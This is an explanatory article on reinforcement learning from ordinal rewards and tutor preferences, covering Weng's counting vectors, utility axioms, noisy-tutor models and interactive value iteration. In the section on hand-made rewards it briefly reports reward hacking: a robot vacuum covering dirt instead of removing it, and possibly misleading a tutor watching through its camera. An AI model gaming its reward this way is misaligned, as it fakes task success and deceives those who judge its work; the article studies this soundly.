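# Reinforcement learning from preferences and ordinal rewards when feedback is unreliable or non-numeric

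## Why numeric rewards are hard to set, and what can replace them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, uses trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number the learner receives after each action, and somebody has to choose those numbers. This is easy in backgammon, because a game ends in a win or a loss. It is much harder to choose rewards for a robot that hands a bottle to a walking person, or for a drug schedule that shrinks a tumour but also poisons the patient.

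Since about 2010, a number of researchers have tried to replace numeric rewards with weaker information, either ordered grades (bad, fair, good) or the judgement of a tutor, human or program, that one behaviour is better than another. Tutors make mistakes, so much of this work concerns how a learner should handle judgements that may be wrong.

### The standard problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

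A policy π is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. If the rewards along the way are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the discounted return of the trajectory is

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount makes later rewards count for less and keeps an endless sum finite. Because transitions involve chance, one policy can produce many trajectories, and the value function V(s) gives the average return from state s under the policy. It satisfies

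V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state.

Q-learning finds such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each time it takes an action, sees a reward r and lands in a state s′, it corrects the estimate:

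Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ).

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the difference between the value estimated from the latest step and the learner's previous estimate.

All of these formulas add rewards, multiply them by a discount factor and average them over random outcomes. A grade such as "fair" supports none of these operations, because half of a "fair" and the sum of a "good" and a "bad" are undefined.

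### What goes wrong with hand-made rewards

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) attributes most of the difficulty of setting numeric rewards to four problems. The best known is reward hacking, where the learner maximises the reward as written without doing the intended task. The survey gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no more dirt, and so can earn the reward by covering the dirt instead of removing it.

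Reward shaping causes a different difficulty. A learner rewarded only at the goal gets no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. The rewards then have to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these two purposes are hard to balance.

Other tasks seem to call for infinite rewards, because some outcome, such as a patient's death, must be avoided above all else. An infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, because every policy with any chance of that outcome would have a value of minus infinity, and the learner could no longer tell a careful policy from a reckless one. The designer therefore has to pick a finite penalty, which other rewards can outweigh. Finally, a task may have several conflicting objectives. Combining them into one number requires weights that often nobody knows, so designers try several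 and look at the behaviour that results.

One example that recurs in this literature has both of the last two problems. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) simulated a chemotherapy trial with 1,000 virtual patients. Each patient received a dose every month for six months, mostly at random, and the researchers then used Q-learning to estimate from the records which dose suits which condition. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and both tumour size and toxicity raise the risk of death. The reward was the sum of three parts, for survival, wellness and tumour size. It subtracted 60 points for a death and added 15 for a cure. They chose 60 because overall survival is the main endpoint in most phase III trials, the large late-stage trials of a treatment.

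That is a good reason for a large penalty, but it doesn't explain why the penalty should be 60 rather than 40 or 600. One death weighs as much as four cure bonuses, so, other things being equal, the learner will favour a treatment that kills one more patient in a hundred if it earns the cure bonus for more than four others. Some doctors might defend that rate, but the learner will apply it whether or not they do.

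Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, counted four thresholds and eight scores that somebody had to set in this reward, and called the −60 "a rather arbitrary number". They then reran the simulation with slightly different settings, replacing the numeric reward with comparisons between courses of treatment. A course in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one course is better if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and better on at least one. If neither course meets that test, or if the patient dies in both, the two are incomparable.

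On 200 new virtual patients, the policy learned from these comparisons ranked better on death rate than four fixed doses and a random one, and the differences were statistically significant. This result is encouraging but limited. The test did not include a policy trained on the original numeric reward, so we cannot tell whether comparisons work better than a well-chosen number. A program, rather than a doctor, made the comparisons from the simulated outcomes. The trade-off also remains, because the rule does not rank two treatments when one is gentler and the other leaves a smaller tumour.

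Designers of dosing systems still adjust their rewards by hand. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning* describes a Q-learning agent that sets doses of the drug givinostat for polycythemia vera, a chronic blood cancer. The agent's developers were satisfied with the dosing only after they added smoothed penalties for severe toxicity to the reward during training.

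Wirth and colleagues argue that with preferences, the designer doesn't have to choose arbitrary reward values, shape the reward or fix trade-offs in advance. They rightly don't claim that preferences prevent reward hacking. If a robot vacuum cleaner can earn a numeric reward by keeping dirt out of its camera's view, it can also mislead a tutor who judges it through that camera.

### The two-state example

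The exact numbers assigned to rewards can matter a great deal, even when their order is right. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) shows this with a small problem that has two states, three rewards (best, middle and worst) and a discount factor of 0.5.

In state 1, the learner chooses between a steady action and a risky one. The steady action earns the middle reward and keeps the learner in state 1. The risky action earns the best reward, but half the time it moves the learner to state 2 instead of keeping it in state 1. State 2 has a single action, which earns the worst reward and returns the learner to state 1. So there are two policies to compare, always taking the steady action in state 1 or always taking the risky one.

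The steady policy earns the middle reward m at every step, and its value in state 1 is m + m/2 + m/4 + … = 2m. For the risky policy, write b for the best reward and w for the worst. The value equation gives

V(1) = b + 0.5 · ( 0.5·V(1) + 0.5·V(2) ) and V(2) = w + 0.5·V(1),

and solving the pair gives V(1) = 1.6b + 0.4w. Weng tries two sets of numbers:

| Rewards (best, middle, worst) | Value of steady policy | Value of risky policy | Better policy |
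|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 3.2 | risky |
| 10, 9, 0 | 18 | 16 | steady |

Both sets rank the rewards in the same order, but the better policy changes because the spacing between the rewards is different. If we rescale the rewards so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1, the steady policy is better whenever the middle reward is above 0.8. In the first set the middle reward is 0.5, so the extra reward from the risky action is worth an occasional visit to state 2. In the second it is 0.9, so the risky action gains very little and may lead to a whole step with zero reward. A designer who knows only the order of the rewards has no grounds for choosing either policy.

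Weng built the problem to produce this reversal, so it doesn't show how often real tasks behave this way. He also shows that the size of the reward doesn't matter if the reward takes only two values, zero and one other number. Replacing that number with any other of the same sign multiplies the value of every policy by the same positive factor, so the optimal policy stays the same. This covers tasks where all goal states are equally good and nothing else matters. Once the designer needs two different nonzero rewards, the optimal policy can depend on the numbers chosen.

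### Ordinal rewards and preferences

Two kinds of information can take the place of the numbers, and it is easy to run them together because both are about order.

An ordinal reward is a level on a scale where the order of the levels is known but the distances between them are not. The environment supplies it at every step, as it would a numeric reward. *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* (Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, 2013) gives the example of a doctor who will readily report that a patient is "in a critical condition" or "doing well" but is unlikely to put a precise number on either. Fürnkranz and colleagues give a similar example from football, where a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but few people would want to say by how much.

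A preference is a statement that one action, state or trajectory is better than another. It comes from a tutor, usually in answer to a question called a query. Answering queries takes the tutor's time, unlike step-by-step rewards, so a learner that asks about everything is of little use. But a preference between whole trajectories can provide information that a ranked scale lacks. In the two-state example, the scale alone doesn't determine which policy is better. If a tutor reliably prefers the long-run results of the risky policy to those of the steady one, the middle reward must be less than 0.8 of the way from the worst reward to the best.

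Ordinal feedback can be turned into preferences, since anything graded "good" is preferable to anything graded "fair". But Wirth and colleagues note that pairwise preferences alone are not enough to recover a grading. Weng and colleagues use both kinds of feedback. In their method, the environment grades every step, the learner counts how often it has received each grade, discounting later steps, and the tutor compares these counts only when the learner cannot decide by itself.

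None of this allows yet for a tutor who errs. The most common way to do so is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from work on paired comparisons published in 1952. It supposes that each option X has a utility U(X), a number that expresses how good the tutor finds it, even if the tutor could never state that number. The probability that the tutor prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · ( U(A) − U(B) ) ) ).

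The parameter c ≥ 0 measures the tutor's precision. At c = 0, the tutor picks either option with equal probability. As c grows without limit, the probability that the tutor picks the option with higher utility approaches 1. For values in between, the probability of picking an option rises along an S-shaped curve as its utility increases relative to the other's, so the tutor often makes mistakes when the utilities are close but rarely when they are far apart.

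Suppose the tutor in the two-state example values the rewards at 2, 1 and 0. The risky policy then leads by 1.2. A tutor with c = 1 prefers it about 77% of the time, and one with c = 3 about 97% of the time. If the tutor instead values the rewards at 10, 9 and 0, the steady policy leads by 2, and a tutor with c = 1 prefers it about 88% of the time.

Doubling every utility in the formula and halving c leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The answers alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a precise tutor with mild preferences from an imprecise one with strong preferences, and Weng and colleagues hold c constant while they fit the utilities.

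A more basic assumption is that the utilities exist at all. The call for papers for the 2013 ECML/PKDD workshop *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback* described the dilemma. Assuming a hidden numeric reward forces all trajectories into a single ranking, which doesn't fit cases like the two cancer treatments that nobody can compare. Methods that don't assume a hidden numeric reward are more general, but they lose properties that the standard algorithms rely on.

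### Where the field came from

Several groups published these ideas between 2011 and 2013. Weng's paper on ordinal rewards appeared in 2011. That year, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a learner show policies to an expert, who said which was better, and the learner used the answers to search for further policies. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and their co-workers presented a method that learns to rank the actions in each state, in a talk that VideoLectures published as *Preference-based policy iteration* (2011); the paper with the cancer simulation is the extended version. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues published a probabilistic method for learning policies from comparisons of short trajectories. In 2013, Weng and Zanuttini let a learner with ordinal rewards ask questions of a tutor who never makes a mistake.

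The workshop brought many of these people together in Prague on 23 September 2013, as part of the European machine-learning conference ECML/PKDD. According to the conference programme, the organisers wanted to connect parallel lines of research that had had little contact. One paper there, by Weng and colleagues, dropped the assumption that the tutor never makes mistakes. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) presented a preliminary survey of the field, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that the field had no common definition of a preference and no agreement on what a method may assume about the underlying decision process. According to the 2017 survey, which grew out of that paper, most publications still did not state their assumptions.

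## Decision processes with ordinal rewards

An ordinal-reward decision process has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor γ as the standard model, but taking an action in a state earns a level on a scale r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ, where r₁ is the worst, instead of a number. Weng gives the example of a robot crossing hostile ground. Its designers know from past observations which zones are safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous, but not how many mildly dangerous steps are as bad as one very dangerous step. Weng takes the transition probabilities as given because they can be estimated from experiments, whereas the worth of a reward has to come from somebody's preferences.

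### Counting rewards instead of adding them

Nobody can add a "fair" to a "good", but a learner can count how many of each it has received. Weng replaces each level with a vector of n entries, which has a 1 in the position of that level and 0 everywhere else. In the two-state example, the worst reward becomes (1, 0, 0), the middle one (0, 1, 0) and the best (0, 0, 1). We can add, discount and average vectors, so the value equation works again, one entry at a time:

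N(s) = e(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) · N(s′),

where e(s, a) is the vector for the reward that action a earns in state s. N(s) is the policy's counting vector. Each entry is the average number of times the learner receives that reward when it starts in s, with later occurrences discounted.

The steady policy earns the middle reward at every step, so its counting vector in state 1 is (0, 2, 0). For the risky policy,

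N(1) = (0, 0, 1) + 0.25·N(1) + 0.25·N(2) and N(2) = (1, 0, 0) + 0.5·N(1).

Putting the second equation into the first gives 0.625·N(1) = (0.25, 0, 1), so N(1) = (0.4, 0, 1.6).

The entries of each vector add up to 2. Weng's *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) proved that the totals always agree when the process runs forever. The learner receives exactly one reward at each step, so the discounted counts total 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) whatever it does. If the rewards are later given numerical values, we can recover the ordinary value by multiplying each count by its reward's value and adding the results.

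### What the counts leave out

A counting vector does not record the order of the rewards. Without discounting, a patient who goes from critical to well over six months has the same counts as one who goes from well to critical. Discounting preserves some information about timing, because earlier rewards weigh more, but very different histories can still have equal counts. With γ = 0.5, one best reward followed by the worst reward forever gives (1, 0, 1), since ½ + ¼ + … = 1, and so does one worst reward followed by the best reward forever. Many people would strongly prefer the history that ends well, but a method that compares counting vectors must treat them as equal.

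Averaging loses information about variation. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a learner that receives a random first reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses whether the second is 0 or 1. Always choosing the opposite of the first reward gives one 0 and one 1 every time, while always repeating it gives two 0s or two 1s. If the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, both policies average one 0 and one 1, so their counting vectors are identical, but anyone who dislikes variation will prefer choosing the opposite.

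Averaging also has the advantage of accounting for dangers that the learner risked but happened to escape. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a single trajectory doesn't settle how to judge them. In the two-state example, a lucky run of the risky policy never reaches state 2 and has the counting vector (0, 0, 2), which looks perfect, but the policy's counting vector also reflects the unlucky runs.

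The standard model omits the same information, because its value is a weighted sum of these counts. So a designer who would have accepted numeric rewards loses nothing by using counts instead. The difficulty is deciding which of two count vectors is better.

### Comparing counting vectors

The most cautious rule is stochastic dominance. For each level, it looks at how often a policy earns that level or better, and it prefers a policy only if that policy is at least as good at every level. In the two-state example it gives no verdict:

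| Discounted count in state 1 | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst reward or better | 2 | 2 |
| Middle reward or better | 2 | 1.6 |
| Best reward | 0 | 1.6 |

The steady policy has the higher number in the second row, and the risky policy has the higher number in the third. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) gives a formula that explains dominance. If w, m and b are the unknown numerical values of the three levels, a policy's value is w times the first row, plus (m − w) times the second, plus (b − m) times the third. Neither m − w nor b − m can be negative, so a policy with the higher number in every row has the higher value for any w, m and b that respect the order.

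If each policy leads in some row, however, we can make either one win by putting nearly all the distance into the gap where it leads. Weng's second set of numbers, 10, 9 and 0, makes the steady policy win by putting nine tenths of the distance between worst and middle. Dominance therefore gives exactly the conclusions that the order alone supports. These are often too few to choose a policy, because the number of policies that no other policy dominates can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

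A lexicographic order can rank any two policies. It compares the counts of the best reward first, looks at the second-best only if those are equal, and so on. It picks the risky policy, because 1.6 is more than 0, and would do so even if the middle reward were almost as good as the best. Weng objects that this forbids all compensation, so that one best reward beats a hundred second-best ones. Looking first for the fewest worst rewards would select the steady policy, but this is just as inflexible. A designer may want this rule when the worst level is a patient's death, but it also means that the smallest difference in the risk of death overrides any difference in suffering.

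Weighted sums do allow compensation. With the worst reward at 0 and the best at 1, the steady policy is worth 2m and the risky one 1.6, so the threshold for m is again 0.8. This is because four fifths of the risky policy's total count of 2 are best rewards and one fifth are worst rewards. Comparing the policies is therefore the same as comparing the middle reward for certain with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst.

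### When suitable weights exist

A weighted sum is only one way to combine counts, and Weng asks what somebody's preferences must be like for it to represent them. He gives three axioms:

- A1: The person can rank any two counting vectors, or call them equally good, and the rankings are transitive. If N is at least as good as N′ and N′ is at least as good as N″, then N is at least as good as N″.
- A2: Adding the same reward to two vectors does not change which of them is better.
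- A3: If N is better than N′, however slightly, then enough copies of that advantage outweigh any disadvantage elsewhere.

Dominance fails A1 because it leaves some pairs unranked. The lexicographic order satisfies A1 and A2 but fails A3, because no number of second-best rewards makes up for one best reward.

Weng's representation theorem states that preferences satisfy A1 to A3 if and only if there is a number u(rₖ) for each level such that

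N is at least as good as N′ exactly when Σ Nₖ·u(rₖ) ≥ Σ N′ₖ·u(rₖ).

A weighted sum obeys the axioms, which is easy to check. The proof of the converse borrows from measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent qualities such as length. Suppose we have a pile of rods and no ruler. We can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and we can join rods end to end. Joining rods of equal length to both doesn't change which is longer, and enough copies of a short rod will exceed any long one. These facts are enough to assign each rod a number so that the number for a joined rod is the sum of the numbers for its parts.

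Under Weng's axioms, counting vectors behave like the rods, with addition in place of joining. So there is a function φ that preserves the ranking and satisfies φ(N + N′) = φ(N) + φ(N′). Every vector N is the sum of N₁ copies of the unit vector for level 1, N₂ copies of the unit vector for level 2 and so on. Its score is therefore φ(N) = Σₖ Nₖ u(rₖ), where u(rₖ) is the value of φ at the unit vector for level k.

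The short printed proof relies on slightly more than the axioms provide. A2 as printed covers adding one whole reward at a time, but the measurement theorem requires the same property to hold when any common vector is added, including one with fractional entries. Additivity also covers only rational counts unless we assume some continuity. Neither gap is likely to matter for preferences a real person might hold.

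The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist but doesn't identify them. In the two-state example, someone who values the middle reward at 0.5 and someone who values it at 0.9 want different policies, yet both satisfy all three axioms. So the theorem doesn't justify simply choosing 2, 1 and 0. It also depends on a separate assumption, which Weng makes before stating the axioms, that only the counts matter. Weng is right that the standard model implicitly relies on the axioms and this assumption, but his description of the axioms as natural is more doubtful.

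### Preferences that break the axioms

Fürnkranz and colleagues judged cancer treatments partly by peak toxicity. Suppose a doctor cares only about the worst month. The doctor prefers six mild months to five mild months and a severe one. If we add a severe month to both courses, the doctor considers them equally bad, which A2 forbids.

A2 also fails if the doctor accepts at most two severe months. Suppose course A has two severe months and four good ones, and course B has one severe month, one good one and four fair ones. Both are acceptable, and the doctor prefers A for its good months. If each course gains one more severe month, A has three and becomes unacceptable, so the doctor now prefers B.

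Limits on averages cause a more serious problem for weighted sums. Suppose the designer in the two-state example wants as many best rewards as possible, with an average of at most 0.3 worst rewards. The risky policy exceeds the limit, and the steady policy earns no best rewards. But the learner could toss a biased coin at the start and follow the risky policy with probability 0.75, which gives average counts of (0.3, 0.5, 1.2). The designer prefers this to either policy on its own. No weighted sum can rank the coin toss above both policies, because its value is an average of theirs.

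Later researchers avoided assuming that counts are enough by starting from preferences over whole histories and over lotteries between them. They built on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which assumes four axioms. Completeness and transitivity correspond to A1. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which is better. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

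Bowling and colleagues note that these axioms already yield a reward of sorts, which is the amount by which each step changes the utility of the history so far. Computing it may require remembering the whole history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories. They prove that such a reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold.

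Peak toxicity violates the fifth axiom as soon as there are three levels. Putting a moderate month before two histories erases the difference between a mild history and a moderate one but preserves the difference between a moderate history and a severe one, and no single factor can do both. The usual repair is to include more of the past in the state, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) also suggest in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. If the state includes the highest toxicity so far, the reward can penalize each new peak. The same approach works for a limit of two severe months per patient. It doesn't work for a limit on averages, which Bowling and colleagues show can violate independence and continuity, so that no utility over histories represents it.

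Extra memory also has a drawback, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give this as one reason for studying rewards that ignore history. For each of three kinds of task (a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies and a partial ranking of trajectories), they found instances that no such reward can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple example, the task "always go in the same direction". If such a reward makes always going north and always going south both optimal, then north and south are both optimal actions in every state, so a learner that keeps switching between them is optimal too.

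Bowling and colleagues reply that a similar example from Abel and colleagues breaks the fifth axiom, and that a richer state resolves it. In another example, Abel and colleagues rank two policies that differ only in how they act in a state neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues answer that these policies produce identical outcomes, so they should rank equally, which seems fair if goals concern outcomes.

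Weng's counts also assume that one discount factor applies everywhere. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that if a person can ignore the past when comparing futures, and satisfies the four classic axioms, the utility of a trajectory is

u = r + m · (utility of the rest),

where both the reward r and the multiplier m can differ from step to step. A plain sum of rewards, with m = 1 throughout, requires a stronger axiom.

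Pitis gives an example of utilities that no fixed discount fits. A walker follows a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path and may jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns utilities to staying on each path and to four routes that change level. With γ = 0.9, rewards fitted to the other routes give two of the three paths that stay on one level values of −30 and −20, which is the wrong order. Every other fixed discount below 1 also reverses their order. An ordinary decision process with a fixed discount can still reproduce the optimal policy and its value, but it may rank inferior policies wrongly. This matters when a tutor must compare the imperfect policies of a learner that is still improving.

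Adding memory to the state does not address the objection to A1 and A3. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the axioms behind numeric rewards rules out goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, a doctor violates A1 by declining to rank a gentler treatment against a more effective one, and violates A3 by refusing to trade a death for any number of cures.

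### Reference points

For people who accept the axioms, Weng proposes deriving the missing numbers from a reference point, a collection of rewards used to judge every policy. In the 2012 version, a policy's score is the probability that a reward drawn at random from its counts is at least as good as one drawn from the reference.

Take a reference with equal parts of worst, middle and best. The worst reward matches or beats a third of the draws, the middle reward two thirds and the best reward all of them. The steady policy always supplies the middle reward and scores 0.67. The risky policy supplies the worst reward a fifth of the time and the best four fifths of the time, so it scores 0.2 × ⅓ + 0.8 × 1 = 0.87. Other references give other results:

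| Reference point | Score of steady policy | Score of risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of each reward | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| The steady policy | 1 | 0.8 |
| The risky policy | 0.2 | 0.84 |

Choosing a reference determines m. On the scale from 0 to 1, m equals the share of middle rewards among the reference's rewards above the worst. The uniform reference gives m = 0.5, the same spacing as 2, 1 and 0. Weng observes that equally spaced rewards always correspond to a uniform reference, so designers who number their levels 0, 1, 2 and so on have chosen a uniform reference without knowing it. Using the steady policy as the reference gives m = 1, so the best reward counts as no better than the middle one.

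The scores depend heavily on how ties are counted. The steady policy scores 1 against itself only because a tie counts as a win. If a draw must be strictly better to count, the steady policy scores 0 and the risky policy still scores 0.8. In the 2011 paper, how ties count depends on which level is neutral, meaning neither good nor bad. They count as wins if the worst level is neutral and as losses if the best level is. Weng suggests using a policy already in operation as the reference to find a better one. This search can fail when ties count as wins, because the steady policy already has a perfect score against itself.

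Weng shows that comparing policies directly with each other, rather than with a fixed reference, can lead to cycles when the preferred policy is the one that more often earns the better reward. Suppose that, on a five-level scale, policy A earns the second-best level 51% of the time and the worst 49%. Policy B always earns the third-best level, and policy C earns the best level 49% of the time and the fourth-best 51%. Then A beats B with probability 0.51, B beats C with probability 0.51, and C beats A with probability 0.74. A fixed reference prevents such cycles because it gives every policy a single score.

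A reference can also be easier to justify than a list of numbers. For the robot, it could be a path its designers find acceptable, and for a program that plays a strategy game, it could be the recorded play of a good human. But Weng concedes that the method moves the difficulty from choosing numbers to choosing a reference. In the same paper, he therefore proposed comparing policies by quantiles, such as the median reward, which need no numbers.

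### When the lowest reward can be zero

In the two-state example, we could set the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1 without changing how the policies rank. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's value by the same constant. Adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's value by 2c, because each policy's counts total 2.

Weng notes that this fails if the process has a final state in which the learner takes no further action. Suppose that state 1 also offers a stopping action, which earns the middle reward once and ends the process. Its counting vector is (0, 1, 0), with a total of only 1. Subtracting 10 from every reward now changes the best choice:

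| Rewards (best, middle, worst) | Steady | Risky | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| 0, −1, −10 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

The spacing between rewards is the same in both rows, and the steady policy stays 2 ahead of the risky one. But the learner should continue if the rewards are positive and stop as soon as it can if they are negative. A designer who habitually sets the lowest reward to zero may not notice that this treats even the worst step as no worse than ending the episode.

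The 2011 paper deals with this by requiring a neutral level, which can be added to a vector without making it better or worse. A finished process can then earn the neutral reward forever, which makes all the totals equal again. When all histories are equally long, the designer has to find n − 2 numbers for a scale of n levels, which in the two-state example is just m. When their lengths differ, the designer also has to decide where on the scale the neutral level, or zero, belongs.

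## Finding the reward values by questioning a reliable tutor

Weng's theorem guarantees that suitable reward values exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms, but the learner still has to find them. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini (2013) proposed asking a tutor to compare collections of rewards, but only when the learner can't continue without an answer. Their method assumes that the learner already knows the transition probabilities and the order of the rewards, and that the tutor never makes a mistake.

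### How each answer narrows the possible values

If we set the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1, a scale of n levels has n − 2 unknown values. For Weng's robot, "very dangerous" is worth 0 and "safe" is worth 1. From the order, we know only that the value x of a dangerous step and the value y of a mildly dangerous one satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ 1. The possible pairs (x, y) form a triangle. With more levels, the possible values form a polytope, a region with flat faces and one dimension for each unknown value.

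Suppose the learner asks whether one very dangerous step and one mildly dangerous step are together at least as good as two dangerous steps. If the tutor says yes, then y ≥ 2x. The line y = 2x cuts the triangle into two equal parts, so either answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. In general, an answer that N is at least as good as N′ adds the inequality

Σ (Nₖ − N′ₖ)·rₖ ≥ 0

to the list that defines the polytope, where rₖ is the unknown value of level k.

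Many comparisons don't need a question, because earlier answers already settle them. The learner can check this with linear programs, which find the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum under a list of linear inequalities. It compares two counting vectors N and N′ as follows:

1. It checks for dominance, which only requires adding up counts.
2. If neither vector dominates, it finds the smallest value that Σ (Nₖ − N′ₖ)·rₖ can take in the polytope. If this is zero or more, N is at least as good whatever the true values are.
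3. Otherwise it finds the largest value of the same sum. If this is zero or less, N′ is at least as good.
4. If the sum can be either positive or negative, it asks the tutor and adds the new inequality.

In the two-state example, the only unknown is the middle reward m, and the polytope is the interval from 0 to 1. The steady policy's counting vector is (0, 2, 0) and the risky policy's is (0.4, 0, 1.6), so the steady policy's value minus the risky policy's is 2m − 1.6. This difference ranges from −1.6 to 0.4. Because it can be negative or positive, the learner has to ask the tutor which policy is better. The answer "steady is better" narrows m to between 0.8 and 1.

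### A complete run

The learner builds up these final vectors by value iteration, a standard method for decision processes with known transition probabilities. All values start at zero. In each round, the learner uses the previous round's values to calculate the value of each action in each state, and keeps the best value for each state. After t rounds, it has the best values achievable in t steps. Weng and Zanuttini do the same with counting vectors, using the four steps above to decide which vector is best.

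Here is what happens in state 1 if the tutor values the middle reward at 0.9:

| Round | Steady action | Risky action | Steady is better if | How the learner decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | never | risky dominates |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 1.25) | m > 0.75 | tutor picks steady |
| 3 | (0, 1.5, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 1.25) | m > 0.8 | tutor picks steady |
| 4 | (0, 1.75, 0.125) | (0.25, 0.5, 1.125) | m > 0.8 | earlier answers settle it |

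The threshold stays at 0.8 in every later round, so two questions are enough. A tutor who values the middle reward at 0.5 has to answer only one, because m ≤ 0.75 determines the answer in every later round.

Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions needed to find an optimal policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Roughly, this is because the learner makes fewer comparisons per state in each round than there are actions, and value iteration needs a polynomial number of rounds for a fixed discount factor. In practice, the tutor answers only a tiny fraction of the comparisons. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, ran the original algorithm on random problems with 300 states, five actions, ten reward levels and a discount factor of 0.95. Such a run takes roughly a hundred rounds or more, and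 therefore over 100,000 comparisons, but the learner asked only about 120 questions.

That is still a lot of work for the tutor, especially since a ten-level scale has only eight unknown values. The method makes sense only if people find making 120 comparisons easier than giving eight numbers. Gilbert and colleagues think comparisons are much less demanding, but these comparisons are not simple. Because of discounting and averaging, the tutor has to weigh one list of up to ten fractional counts against another.

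### Asking fewer questions

In the run above, the round 3 answer makes the round 2 answer redundant, since any m above 0.8 is also above 0.75. The original algorithm queries the tutor as soon as it reaches two vectors it can't compare. Gilbert and colleagues reduced the number of questions in three ways.

The learner works out the vectors for all actions before asking the tutor anything, because two actions don't need to be compared if a third beats both.

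They also made the learner choose the most informative question from those pending across all states. Of the three measures of informativeness they tried, the best, by a small margin, uses random sampling. The learner draws 5,000 sets of reward values from the polytope and picks the question that divides them most evenly, so that either answer removes about half of the polytope.

Finally, the algorithm lets the learner make small mistakes in early rounds, when its vectors cover only a few steps and are poor guides to the long run. In round t, the learner treats one vector as better than another if the linear program shows that it can't be worse by more than e⁻ᵗ. This margin is 0.37 in round 1 but below 0.0001 by round 10, so early mistakes may slow the algorithm down but don't change its final result.

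They tested the changes on random problems and on two more realistic ones. One is the allocation of computing resources to two servers as demand varies, and the other is prompting a person with dementia through a daily task such as handwashing without being too intrusive. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs, with each row adding one change to the row above:

| Version | Random, 300 states | Servers | Dementia assistance |
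|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 120 | 189 | 170 |
| Questions delayed | about 85 | 109 | 115 |
| Most informative first | about 55 | 87 | 78 |
| Early mistakes allowed | about 40 | 66 | 71 |

Together the changes remove between 58% and 67% of the questions. The number of questions depends much more on the number of reward levels than on the number of states, which makes sense because each new level adds an unknown value, while a new state only adds more comparisons of the same kind. The answers came from randomly generated reward values, so the experiments don't measure how hard people would find the questions.

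The learner asks fewer questions if it waits even longer before asking them. In a preliminary test on problems with 50 states, Gilbert and colleagues let the learner wait three rounds before asking, and it needed only about 25 questions. But waiting means keeping several candidate vectors for each state from round to round, and their number can quickly become unmanageable.

In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016) have the learner compute a set of candidate policies before it asks any questions. The set doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the learner can compute it once and reuse it for many users. To keep the set manageable, their method groups similar policy changes and drops candidates very close to others, so the final policy is only approximately the best.

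### Limiting the worst-case loss

In the earlier *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) give each combination of state and action its own unknown reward, rather than assuming a ranked scale. The learner knows only a lower and an upper bound for each reward. It looks for a policy that can't turn out much worse than the best one, instead of asking questions until it can settle every comparison.
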